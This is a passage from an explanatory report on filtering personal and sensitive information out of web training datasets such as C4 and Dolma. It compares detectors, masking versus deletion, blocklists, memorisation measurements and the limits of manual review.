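The training set included 954 such texts, each about an identifiable person's medical history, disability or involvement in crime. Other subjects, such as religion and race, had too few examples for training. The researchers added 8,586 texts that both small models had labelled harmless, so that a tenth of the training set was sensitive.

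They first tested the classifiers by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the examples, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating until every fifth had been used for testing. The best classifier, a version of a small language model called ModernBERT, scored above 0.95 for both precision and recall.

The researchers then ran the classifiers on about a million web texts that contained names. Two people checked 50 flagged texts for each of the three subjects. The table gives the precision each person measured and the time each classifier would need to process the full corpus of 184 million texts.

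| Classifier | Precision on web text | Time for 184 million texts |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, which uses word frequencies | 0.23 and 0.22 | Under a day on 8 processor cores |
| ModernBERT | 0.47 and 0.45 | Over a month on 8 graphics processors |
| gpt-oss-120b, with no extra training | 0.71 and 0.69 | Not estimated |

The drop from 0.95 is partly because sensitive texts are rarer on the real web than in the training mix. A classifier with 95% precision and recall on the training mix would find 95 of the 100 sensitive texts in every 1,000 and wrongly flag 5 of the other 900. Minamoto and colleagues' earlier hand check implies that only about one in 130 Japanese texts with names is sensitive, or roughly 750 in 100,000. The same classifier would find about 710 of these and wrongly flag about 550 others, so its precision would be 56%.

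The classifiers were also better at recognising sensitive subjects than at telling whether a text exposed an identifiable person. About 95% of the texts ModernBERT flagged concerned illness, crime or disability, but half of these revealed nothing sensitive about an identifiable person. An article on care for disabled people, for example, might name only the official in charge. The training set probably contained too few of these near misses, because a text could serve as a negative example only if both small models had classified it as harmless. The classifier also has to work out whether a name and a sensitive fact belong together, even when they are far apart in the text.

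Minamoto and colleagues suggest using a fast classifier to find texts on the right subjects and a slower model to pick out those about identifiable people. This seems sensible, since the slower model would have far fewer texts to process. However, the slower model could not recover texts the classifier missed, and the researchers did not measure recall on the web texts.

### Large language models as filters

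Large language models are much better than the cheaper tools at recognising sensitive information. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, compared five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. They treated health, religion, criminal offences, dates of birth and similar details as highly sensitive. Recall on these was as follows:

| Detector | Recall on highly sensitive details |
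|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.07 |
| GLiNER, a small model for finding names and other items | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 |

Presidio's score is low partly because its recognisers were not designed for most of these details, and it would do better on English phone numbers. Much of Privacy Filter's score comes from its broad labels for account and identity numbers, and it still detects religion poorly. The two large models also found 78% and 84% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a social security number, while Presidio found 2%. Even the better of the two missed nearly a quarter of the highly sensitive details, though newer language models may do better.

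Cost is the main obstacle to using such models on a whole web dataset. Šuppa and colleagues calculated that one pass over the Slovak documents with Claude Sonnet 5 would cost about $90,000 with their setup, or $12,000 for the tokens alone. At those rates, a pass over C4 would cost between $170,000 and $1.25 million. These estimates assume that the model receives only the first 400 characters of each document, so checking whole pages would cost considerably more. A dataset builder with its own hardware could use a smaller open model for less.

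*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2 filtered 156 million PDFs for part of Dolma 3, the dataset behind its Olmo 3 models. Ai2's crawler had collected the PDFs mainly from academic sites. The team wanted to remove documents that contain government ID numbers or login details, and those that link a particular person to medical, employment or similar information. It found that the type of document mattered, because a conference paper and a bank statement may both contain a name and an employer, but only the paper is meant for the public.

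The filter works in three steps:

1. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, processes the first page and reports whether it contains sensitive identifiers or links sensitive information to a person.
2. The smaller Gemma 3 4B processes the first 5,000 characters and reports what type of document it is.
3. A set of rules combines the two answers and removes documents with personal information if their type is not "intended for public dissemination".

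This removed 4.9% of the PDFs, or nearly 8 million documents. A filter based only on names and employers would delete every research paper that names its authors. The rule avoids this because it takes account of the setting, as Nissenbaum's theory does.

The rule is less useful when someone publishes another person's details. A local newsletter is intended for the public, so the filter might keep one that names a parishioner with cancer. Checking only the start of each document saves money but misses details that appear later. If a long report on a hospital names a patient only in an appendix, neither model receives that page. Minamoto and colleagues point out that Dolma 3 uses this kind of filtering only on certain parts, such as the PDFs.

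## What is gained and lost by masking details or deleting whole pages?

After a detector finds personal information, the dataset builder can mask it, delete the page or exclude the whole site. Masking replaces the information with a placeholder and keeps the rest of the page. Deleting the page or excluding the site removes more private information but also more harmless text, especially when the detector is wrong.

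| Action | What remains | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the detail | The rest of the page, including names and life stories | One harmless string, such as an order code |
| Delete the page | Other pages about the same person | One harmless page |
| Exclude the site | Copies of its pages on other sites | Possibly thousands of harmless pages |

Deletion therefore needs a more precise detector than masking does. For example, most of the strings that R&R flagged as phone numbers in the Pile were something else. Masking them all would spoil some serial numbers and lines of code, which a language model can probably do without. Deleting every page with such a string would mostly remove pages that contain no phone number.

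### Dolma's rule

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ai2 combined masking and deletion in an English dataset of three trillion tokens. The researchers used search patterns to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. If a document contained five or fewer of these details, they replaced each one with a placeholder naming its type. If it contained six or more, they deleted the document. The researchers reasoned that pages with many phone numbers and email addresses are more likely to reveal other kinds of personal information.

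The Dolma paper reports that 0.02% of the documents from 25 crawls fell under the masking rule and 0.001% under the deletion rule. These shares seem too low, because C4 has about 74 phone numbers and email addresses per 1,000 pages. If only 0.02% of Dolma's documents were masked, with up to five details in each, masking changed at most one detail per 1,000 documents. The deleted documents would then have to average more than 7,000 details each to match C4's rate.

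Weak patterns are unlikely to explain such a large gap, since Dolma used the same detectors that Elazar and colleagues used to count C4's phone numbers, according to Subramani and colleagues. Soldaini and colleagues may have printed fractions as percentages, in which case the true shares would be 2% and 0.1%. That would be closer to FineWeb2, where 3.74% of the sampled Slovak pages contained placeholders. Either way, Dolma's rule masks about 20 documents for each one it deletes. This ratio is plausible because 98% of the C4 pages with any detected personal information had six or fewer items.

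Soldaini and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens and found that the models performed equally well whether details were masked or whole pages were deleted. They expected this result because the filtering rule affects so few documents. It suggests that dataset builders can choose between the two on privacy grounds when few pages are involved, but it would not justify deleting a large part of a dataset.

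Dolma's builders did not apply the rule everywhere. They deleted any Reddit post that contained one of these details, because many posts are too short for masking to leave much. They also deleted code files that contained passwords or access keys. Dolma includes C4, which went through the same masking step, so a partly masked version of C4 is already available.

Masking protects people less in a published dataset than in a trained model. Dolma uses each web page's address as the document's identifier, and according to its documentation, users can match documents to Common Crawl's original files. They may therefore be able to look up a masked phone number. A model trained only on the masked text never receives the number from that page. Deleting the page also removes its address, so the dataset no longer points to the original.

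### A staff directory and a page about one illness

Suppose a town council's website lists twelve employees by name, each with a job title, a direct phone number and a work email address. The phone numbers and email addresses add up to 24 details, so Dolma's rule deletes the page. As Soldaini and colleagues would expect, the page also contains other personal information, but this is just the names and job titles, which the council published so that residents could reach the right person. Masking the contact details would have been enough. Still, little is lost by deleting the page, because a language model would learn almost nothing from a list of job titles.

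Suppose a fundraising page names a woman with leukaemia, describes her treatment and debts, and ends with her brother's email address. Because the address is the only detail that Dolma's patterns detect, its rule masks the address and keeps the rest of the page, including the woman's name, diagnosis and finances. If the brother had asked donors to use a web form instead, the patterns would find nothing and the page would stay unchanged.

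The rule is therefore stricter with the harmless page than with the harmful one. It works well for some pages, such as C4's lists of mobile phone numbers and their owners, because masking the numbers would leave hundreds of names attached to a phone company, while deleting the page removes the names too. But a voter list that gives names, home addresses and voter numbers could stay in the dataset unchanged if it contains no phone numbers or email addresses.

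The threshold is also a simple count, although Soldaini and colleagues describe it as a measure of density. The rule keeps a 50-word page with five phone numbers but deletes a 200-page report with six. False matches count too, so a parts catalogue with six codes that resemble phone numbers would be deleted. Dividing the number of personal details by the length of the page would treat long documents more fairly, but it would still miss the fundraising page.

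Masking names would not fully solve the problem on that page, because readers in her town might still recognise the patient from her treatment and debts, or from her brother. When the story is private, deletion is the better option, and losing one page in 365 million would not noticeably affect a model. The difficulty is finding such pages.

The document-type filter in *Olmo 3* would probably keep the directory, though it might also keep the fundraising page, which is meant to be public. Ai2 used this filter on the PDFs, which supply about 14% of the tokens in Dolma 3's training mix, while web pages supply 76%. The main account of how Ai2 prepared the web pages lists filters for spam, adult sites, language and repeated text, but no step for personal information.

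### What C4's blocklist removed

C4 offers a rare chance to measure how many pages a deletion rule removes, because Ai2 released the dataset both with and without the blocklist of obscene words applied. The card on Hugging Face lists 393,391,519 training pages without the blocklist and 364,868,892 with it, so the blocklist removed 28,522,627 pages, or 7.3%.

The loss of text was much larger. Dodge and colleagues counted 198 billion tokens in the dataset before the deletions and 156 billion after, a drop of 21%. The deleted pages averaged about 1,500 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. One listed word anywhere on a page was enough to delete it, and a long page is more likely to contain one.

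Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small hand-checked sample of deleted pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

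The effect also varied by dialect:

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

A statistical model assigned each page to a variety of English based on its wording. The model was trained on tweets and US census data, so its labels are rough for web pages and do not identify the writers, but the differences are still large enough to matter. The blocklist reduced the share of C4 pages in African American English from about 0.11% to 0.07%.

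Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web datasets. They warn that models trained on the filtered data will work less well on text by and about the people whose pages were removed. They have strong evidence of which pages the blocklist removed, but they did not train models on the filtered and unfiltered versions to measure the effect.

A blocklist of sensitive subjects would probably have the same problem. Someone who wanted to protect patients might delete every page that contains "HIV", "leukaemia" or "psychiatric". This would remove the fundraising page, but also health advice, research news and the writing of patients who chose to discuss their illness in public. Models trained on the remaining pages would then be worse at answering questions about those conditions. The post about a sister's drinking might stay, because it may not contain any medical terms.

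Deleting every page that matches a word list would be inefficient. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the list matched 3% of C4's pages, or about 11 million. If sensitive pages were as common in C4 as the hand check of Japanese web texts with names implied, about one page in 330, or 1.1 million, would be sensitive. Even if the list caught all of them, nine out of ten deleted pages would be harmless. A word list would be more useful as the first stage of the two-stage check that Minamoto and colleagues suggest.

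### Excluding whole sites

Excluding a whole site works best when almost every page on it is a personal record. Blocking two sites, for example, would have removed the copies of the Colorado and Florida voter databases from C4. According to Soldaini and colleagues, Meta reported excluding certain sites known to hold a lot of personal information from the training data for its Llama 2 models. It did not name the sites, so outsiders cannot check whether it chose the right ones.

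In *Octen-WebGR*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer a search with a web page's address, chosen from a table of 201 million. Before releasing the table, they removed all addresses on sites that public blocklists classify as adult, malicious or fraudulent. They also removed individual addresses known to spread malware, and any entry whose text contained an email address or login details.

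This removed 5,310,702 links, or 2.6%, most of them to adult sites. The removed links included the correct page for 1.2% of the searches in their test, and they calculate that the share of searches with the correct page ranked first would fall from 59.6% to 58.7%. The loss is small, partly because people rarely search for most of the removed pages.

Xu and colleagues did not screen for personal pages and relied on takedown requests to remove them. Their check for email addresses would have helped little, because an entry's text contains only the page's address and up to five common searches that lead to it, not the page itself. A person whose illness is described on a listed page must therefore find the link and ask for its removal.

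Public lists of adult sites are easy to reuse because adult content tends to fill whole sites. Sensitive pages are scattered across forums, local newspapers and fundraising sites, where most other pages are harmless. Excluding every patient forum would protect people who wrote there without expecting a wider audience, but it would also remove much of what patients have written about living with their conditions, as a blocklist of illnesses would.

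### How much personal information do models reproduce?

Removing details from a dataset also reduces the risk that a model memorises them. Subramani and colleagues measured this risk in 2026, using the 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses they had confirmed by hand in the Pile. They tested six models from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. For each detail, they gave a model the preceding passage and checked whether it completed the detail exactly.

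The largest model, Pythia-6.9b, completed 13.6% of the details, and the smallest, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7%. The table converts the percentages for three of the models into counts.

| Type of detail | Tested | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 214 | 5 | 27 | 42 |
| IP address | 127 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Phone number | 61 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
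| Phone number with +1 | 81 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 483 | 13 | 40 | 66 |

Larger models reproduced more email and IP addresses, but the increase slowed as models grew. A model with 2.8 billion parameters completed 62 details, only four fewer than the largest. The counts for phone numbers are too small to show a trend. Models also got parts of details right, such as area codes, which they reproduced about five times as often as full phone numbers.

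The Pythia models are now old, and the largest one tested is small. Subramani and colleagues chose them because their training data is public and they come in many sizes. Ai2's OLMo models also have public training data, but the builders of that dataset, Dolma, had already filtered it for the same kinds of detail. Subramani and colleagues recommend much stronger filtering, although they did not train a model on a filtered version of the Pile to see how much the numbers would fall.

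Exact completion may also overstate memorisation, because the passage can reveal the answer. If it introduces Jane Roe of Example Ltd, a model can guess jane.roe@example.com even if the address was not in its training data. Luo, Chen and colleagues examined this in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), using three models trained on mC4, the multilingual version of C4, in 32 languages. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers.

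Luo and colleagues then measured how much of each detail already appeared in the passage. The average overlap was 90% for email addresses the model completed and 50% for those it did not. For phone numbers, the figures were 85% and 18%. In many of the successful phone cases, the passage contained a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two. When they counted only passages with little overlap, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. Giving the model just a person's name and asking for the contact details worked in at most 0.06% of cases.

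This is good evidence that some reported leaks are guesses, and filtering the training data cannot stop a model from guessing an address that follows a common format. But restricting the test to cases with little overlap probably excludes some real memorisation too. A model that produces jane.roe83@example.com after reading the name Jane Roe may have memorised the "83", even though most of the address was in the passage. The share of details that models have memorised probably lies between the results with and without this restriction. The very different rates for Pythia and the mC4 models also reflect differences in training data and in the details sampled, so they don't show the effect of model size.

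Other recent results are mixed. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two small models, with 170 million and 629 million parameters, that generate text by gradually filling in gaps instead of writing from left to right. They reproduced no phone numbers and very few email addresses. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examined models after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose) and found that the amount of personal information they reproduced rose with model size, up to 12 billion parameters.

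The fine-tuning study also found that how often a detail appeared in the data poorly predicted whether a model would reproduce it. This contradicts earlier research in which repetition made memorisation much more likely. The disagreement matters because most dataset builders already remove duplicates to save training time. Deleting exact copies reduced the web pages in *Olmo 3* from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion. If repetition does increase memorisation, removing duplicates also protects privacy, though Ai2 did not design the step for that purpose.

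None of these studies tested today's leading commercial models, whose training data is not public. The studies also concentrate on strings such as email addresses and phone numbers, which are easy to check automatically. It is harder to test whether a model can repeat that a particular woman has leukaemia, because it can state the fact in many ways. Masking her brother's email address would lower the measured rate of memorisation, but it would not make the model less likely to reveal her diagnosis.

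### Removing one person's details can expose another's

Removing one person's details from the training data can change what a model reproduces about other people. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) took real email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from a bankrupt energy company, and inserted each one once into Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on the text and counted the addresses that appeared in its output across a fixed set of tests.

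They then deleted every address the model had produced and repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point. The new model no longer produced those addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. Further rounds exposed more, until the fourth retrained model produced no new ones in the same tests. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance, the researchers retrained five models without deleting anything, and these revealed fewer different addresses than the models trained after a deletion.

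The newly exposed addresses seem to have been nearly memorised already, as they were more predictable to the original model than the addresses that no model ever produced. By removing people's details on request, a company could therefore expose someone who made no request.

Adding addresses had a larger effect. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on growing shares of the same collection. When they let the models vary their output at random, the model trained on half of the addresses produced 57 of them, and the model trained on all of them produced 283. Adding more addresses also made those already in the data easier to reproduce, in one comparison by a factor of about 7.5.

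In this experiment, leaving out half of the addresses reduced the number that the models reproduced by 80%, though the reduction was smaller when the models always chose their most likely output. This suggests that masking can protect some people whose details the filter misses, which supports masking as many details as possible before training, even with an imperfect filter. A real filter might do less well than a random cut, because the addresses it misses tend to be in unusual formats.

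The two findings are compatible because removing many addresses lowers the total number that a model reproduces, while removing a few can change which ones appear. A builder honouring an individual request could therefore also mask similar details more widely and repeat the memorisation tests after retraining.

Later training can also expose details from earlier training data. Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases in which a model could reproduce an address only after it had trained on further text. When they removed later passages that contained similar names and trained again, the model reproduced only 10 of these addresses. An address from a web crawl might therefore surface only after a company fine-tunes the model on its own customer records, and a test done only before fine-tuning would miss it.

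These experiments used only email addresses. Borkar and colleagues expect other kinds of personal information to behave similarly but have not tested this. They also simulated removal requests by repeating only the fine-tuning, not the much longer first stage of training on web text.

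## How far can people reading pages by hand clean a dataset?

Manual filtering, in which people read pages and decide which to keep, edit or delete, can catch private stories that most automated filters miss, such as a post about a brother's stays in psychiatric wards. People read slowly, so this is practical for a few thousand pages but not for the whole of C4.

The table estimates how long one person would need to go through C4 once, using the page counts on its Hugging Face card and a working year of 2,000 hours. One column assumes 30 seconds a page. The other assumes 18,000 words an hour, the speed that *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) reports for hospital doctors who marked personal details in patients' notes.

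| Pages | At 30 seconds a page | At 18,000 words an hour |
|---|---|---|
| C4 training set (364,868,892) | 3.04 million hours, or about 1,500 years | 8.7 million hours, or about 4,400 years |
| C4 validation set (364,608) | 3,000 hours, or 1.5 years | 8,700 hours, or over 4 years |
| A sample of 1,000 | 8 hours | 24 hours |

Thirty seconds allows only a fast skim, since pages average about 430 words and punctuation marks, going by Dodge and colleagues' counts. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, skimming the training set once would cost about $61 million. That is nearly 50 times the cost of using a language model at the higher of Šuppa and colleagues' rates, though the model would receive only the start of each page.

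### What a clean sample proves

Reviewers can read a random sample of a large dataset instead of every page. Suppose someone reads 1,000 random pages from C4 and finds nothing sensitive. If 0.3% of all pages were sensitive, the chance of drawing 1,000 harmless ones would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. The sample therefore gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the share of sensitive pages, which allows about 1.1 million of them in C4. If the true share were 0.1%, or 365,000 pages, more than a third of such samples would contain no sensitive pages.

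A strong guarantee requires a much larger sample. To show with the same confidence that C4 contained fewer than 1,000 sensitive pages, reviewers would have to read about 1.1 million random pages and find none of them sensitive. That would take over 9,000 hours at 30 seconds a page.

Desai, Kaul and colleagues (2021) did an unusually large check by hand for *RedCaps*, a dataset of 12 million captioned images from Reddit. They ran one detector for faces and another for pornography, and removed every image that either flagged. To measure each detector's precision, they looked at 5,000 of the images it had flagged. They then searched 50,000 random images from the cleaned dataset for anything the detectors had missed.

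| | Faces | Nudity or pornography |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 1.2 million | 87,000 |
| Correct among 5,000 removed images | 1,615 (32%) | 65 (1.3%) |
| Found among 50,000 remaining images | 79 | 1 |
| Estimate for the cleaned dataset | 19,000 | 240 |

The estimate for faces is fairly reliable, with a 95% range of about 15,000 to 24,000. The estimate for nudity is based on a single image, so the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 1,300.

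The two checks together also give the detectors' recall, which most audits of web text could not measure. About 32% of the 1.2 million images removed for faces, or 388,000, contained real faces. About 19,000 images with faces remained in the dataset, so the face detector found roughly 95% of the total. The same calculation gives 82% for the pornography detector, but the number of images it missed is so uncertain that its recall could be below 50% or close to 100%.

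Checking 50,000 images is much easier than checking 50,000 web pages. At 30 seconds a page, one person would need about ten working weeks to check the pages. For RedCaps, Desai and colleagues checked only images by hand and screened the captions with a list of offensive words. Each record still includes the Reddit username of the person who posted the image.

### What careful readers overlook

Even if people read every page, some sensitive ones will remain. Suppose 200 of a dataset's 10,000 pages are sensitive. A reviewer who catches 90% of them misses 20. A second reviewer who also catches 90% would leave 2 if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, and more if both tend to overlook the same pages.

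Neamatullah and colleagues' study can be used to test this assumption. Three clinicians separately marked names, dates, places, phone numbers and similar details in 2,434 nursing notes. A program then searched for anything they had missed, and a fourth clinician settled the disagreements. This produced a reference list of 1,779 details, including some that the researchers had added to make the task harder. The table compares the clinicians' average recall with the recall expected if their mistakes were independent.

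| Readers | Expected recall if mistakes were independent | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| One | | 81% |
| Two | 96.4% | 94% |
| Three | 99.3% | 98% |

Two clinicians together missed 6% of the details, compared with the 3.6% expected if their misses were independent, and three missed about 2%, compared with 0.7%. Presumably some details are hard for anyone to notice. A second clinician missed about a third of what the first had missed, and at that rate the second reviewer in the example would leave about six sensitive pages instead of two. The result also depends heavily on the reviewer, since individual clinicians' recall ranged from 63% to 94%.

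Missed pages also weaken the evidence from samples. If a reviewer finds nothing sensitive in 1,000 random pages, the upper limit for C4 is 1.1 million sensitive pages with perfect recall, but about 1.35 million with a recall of 81%.

Many of these mistakes are lapses of attention. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) had clinicians mark personal details in 3,650 records from a group of British hospitals, with two people reading each record. Whenever the two readers' marks differed, one of them had missed a word. Once someone pointed it out, they always agreed on whether it was personal.

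A high rate of agreement between readers can hide missed details. In *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, two readers of clinical notes agreed on more than 99.99% of words, yet the second found an average of 39 further identifying words in every 500 notes. Most words in a note are plainly harmless, and agreement on those raises the percentage. The number of additional details the second reader found is a more useful measure.

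### Disagreement about what is sensitive

Reviewers of web pages have a harder task than clinicians who look for names and dates, because they must also decide what counts as sensitive. Minamoto and colleagues had two people check the labels that a language model had given to 954 Japanese texts about illness, disability and crime. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

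kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On average, the two people accepted about 90% of the labels. If each had accepted 90% at random, both would have accepted a label 81% of the time and both would have rejected it 1% of the time, so they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance. They actually agreed on 92.9%, so kappa is about (0.929 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.61.

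| Label | Texts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 377 | 90.5% | 0.65 |
| Disability | 316 | 96.2% | 0.59 |
| Criminal proceedings | 143 | 97.2% | 0.32 |
| Criminal record | 76 | 96.1% | 0.73 |
| Victim of a crime | 42 | 69.0% | 0.35 |
| All | 954 | 92.9% | 0.61 |

The low kappa for criminal proceedings is not a concern. The two readers disagreed on only about four of the 143 texts, and kappa was low because they accepted nearly all the rest, which made chance agreement very high. For victims of crime, they disagreed on about 13 of 42 texts. Some of these described war or other large-scale events, and others described abuse or sexual harassment that the authorities would be unlikely to record as a crime. The readers had the legal definition, but it did not settle such cases.

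Clearing a page also takes more effort than flagging one, because a reviewer can stop at the first sentence that reveals a named person's illness but has to read the whole page to decide that it contains no such sentence. Minamoto and colleagues give this as the reason agreement was only moderate when reviewers did the same kind of check on texts that the team's classifiers had flagged on the wider web.

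Studies of medical records show a similar pattern for facts that identify someone indirectly. They measure agreement with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines one reader's precision and recall when the other's marks are taken as correct. In *Beyond De-Identification* (2025), two readers of 100 hospital discharge summaries scored 0.87 overall but only 0.41 on the loosely defined category "details". In *MultiGraSCCo* (2026), agreement was 0.85 for facts about family and 0.33 for socio-economic and criminal history, although that category had only 14 examples. Readers therefore seem to agree least on some of the facts that could harm a person most, such as criminal history.

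Readers can also disagree about where a personal detail begins and ends, for example whether "Dr" is part of a name. This matters for masking details but not for deleting pages. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.80 between two sets of annotations of personal details in several languages, ranging from 0.72 for Arabic to 0.88 for Chinese, and attributes most of the disagreement to these boundaries. But a looser matching rule raised the score only to 0.82, so the readers may also have disagreed fairly often about whether to mark something at all.

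People outside research also disagree about how private a text is. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, asked 677 people to rate texts from a set of 250 on a scale from "harmless" to "extremely private". The texts included blog posts, medical questions, Reddit confessions and restaurant reviews. Average agreement between pairs of people was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A single reviewer's decisions therefore partly reflect their own sense of privacy.

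### When the answer is not on the page

Even a reviewer who never lost concentration would miss some sensitive pages. Suppose a blog post says that the head teacher who left a village school last March is being treated for alcoholism. The post doesn't name her, but everyone in the village knows who she is, and anyone else could find out from the school's old newsletters. A reviewer in another country would probably think the post identified nobody.

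A reviewer may also be unable to tell who wrote a page. A first-person account of HIV treatment signed "Jane Roe" could be Jane's own, or a former partner could have posted the same text to humiliate her. The scraped copy doesn't show whether Jane has since deleted the original, either.

Reviewers could answer some of these questions by looking people up, as Hong and colleagues did for the CVs in CommonPool. But if each search took five minutes, 1,000 pages would take 83 hours instead of 8, and reviewers would have to type the names of people with private illnesses into a search engine. For most web pages, it is probably better to assume that someone could identify the person whenever the text gives several specific facts about them.

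### More readers means more exposure

Checking pages by hand exposes private information to more strangers, because reviewers have to read it. To skim C4 within a year, a company would need about 1,500 full-time reviewers, each reading 240,000 pages. If one page in 330 were sensitive, as the hand check of Japanese texts implied, each reviewer would see more than 700 sensitive pages. Having two people read every page would catch more sensitive pages but double the number of times reviewers see one.

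Subramani and colleagues conclude that nobody should outsource hand-checking, because it could expose the personal information to outsiders. They accept that their hand-checked sets stay small as a result. Minamoto and colleagues keep the texts they collected within the research team, but plan to outsource some later annotation under legal safeguards. They need many more examples of rare subjects such as religion and social status, and a small team would struggle to label enough. The disagreement is hard to avoid because the details that most need careful human checking should be seen by as few people as possible.

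A few precautions reduce the exposure. In a second test, Neamatullah and colleagues ran an early version of their software over 1,836 nursing notes before 14 reviewers read them, so the reviewers saw far fewer real details than they would have in the original notes. The reviewers looked for details the software had missed, and the one who found the most received a financial reward. In the notes they shared with other researchers, Neamatullah and colleagues replaced the real details with invented ones, and users had to promise not to try to identify anyone.

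Šuppa and colleagues hid each page's web address from their reviewer to prevent bias. Hiding the address also makes people harder to look up. The drawback for a privacy review is that the address may show whether a story appeared in a national newspaper or on a small patients' forum. A compromise would be to show only the type of site.

The pages can also distress the people who read them. Because their material included pornographic spam, Šuppa and colleagues warned the reviewer in advance and let the reviewer skip any page or stop at any time. Reviewers looking for sensitive pages will read about abuse, illness and death much more often than those reading random pages, so they need at least the same freedom.

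### Dividing the work between programs and readers

A detector can direct reviewers to the pages most likely to be sensitive. By Minamoto and colleagues' figures, about 75 of 10,000 random Japanese texts that contain a name would be sensitive, compared with about 4,600 of 10,000 texts flagged by their ModernBERT classifier. Reviewers would find about 60 times as many sensitive texts in the same reading time.

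However, reviewers who read only flagged pages cannot recover anything the detector missed, and they add mistakes of their own. If a detector finds 80% of sensitive pages and a reviewer recognises 90% of those, together they catch 72% of the sensitive pages. Reviewing flagged pages helps only by saving harmless ones from deletion. In a dataset the size of C4, losing a harmless page matters very little, so it may be better to delete everything the detector flags. The reviewers could then check a random sample of the pages it did not flag, as Desai and colleagues did with images.

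Having software mark likely personal details on the page can also speed up reading. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* describes this approach for 2,100 Australian pathology reports, and warns that poor marking can slow reviewers down because they have to correct it. The fastest of the three arrangements it compares had two people work one after the other, with little loss of quality. But if the second person can see the first one's marks, their decisions are not independent, so comparing them gives a less reliable estimate of how much both missed.

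#### Reviewing sites instead of pages

One decision about a site can cover thousands of pages. For RedCaps, Desai and colleagues chose 350 Reddit communities by hand, mostly about subjects such as animals, food and scenery, and left out those devoted to selfies or celebrities. Their later checks suggested that about 3% of the images collected from these communities still contained faces. Choosing sources by hand therefore kept the share of images with faces small, but they still needed a face detector.

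C4 has about 15 million sites, too many to inspect individually. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 10,000 largest would need about 830 hours and would probably catch large sites made up of personal records, such as the copied voter databases.

Mistakes also do more harm when a rule removes many pages. In Šuppa and colleagues' audit of Slovak web text, a language model proposed removing everything on two free hosting services, which together supplied 1.4 million pages, mostly machine-made spam. A native speaker labelled 19 of the pages and judged 14 defective. Those labels support the rule, but they also imply that about 370,000 of the pages were acceptable, with a plausible range of 170,000 to 690,000. Before removing a whole site for privacy reasons, a dataset builder should have someone read considerably more than 19 pages.

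#### Written rules with examples

Reviewers are more consistent when they have decided the difficult cases in advance. Šuppa and colleagues had to clarify what counted as "junk" after their reviewer had labelled 117 of the 255 pages. The reviewer went over the earlier labels and kept them, but did not judge those pages afresh. A trial on 50 or 100 pages would expose many gaps in the definitions before the main review starts.

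A set of rules for sensitive pages might include examples like these:

| Page | Possible decision |
|---|---|
| A news report on a minister's conviction for fraud | Keep |
| A local report on a private person's old drink-driving conviction | Delete |
| An obituary that gives the cause of death | Keep, unless it reveals an inherited illness in living relatives |
| A signed article by a patient who campaigns about her illness | Keep |
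| A relative's post about the same illness, with the patient's name | Delete |

Other builders could reasonably choose differently, as long as all their reviewers follow the same rules and the published dataset includes them.

Asking reviewers about people instead of words may also help. In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026), five annotators listed each person described in a text and what a reader could learn about them. On the documents that more than one annotator read, they identified the same people in over 94% of cases and gave matching details in over 90%. The texts were legal documents and short online posts, so the method may work less well on long, untidy web pages. But it makes the reviewer connect a name at the top of a page with an illness mentioned near the end, which Minamoto and colleagues found hard for a classifier.

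#### Counting what two readers find

Two people who review the same pages independently can estimate how many sensitive pages they both missed. The researcher marked 40 of 1,000 C4 pages as sensitive. Suppose a colleague reads the same pages separately and marks 35, including 30 that the researcher also marked. The colleague has then found 75% of the researcher's pages. If she also found 75% of all the sensitive pages, the total is 35 / 0.75, or about 47. Together they have found 45, so about two remain.

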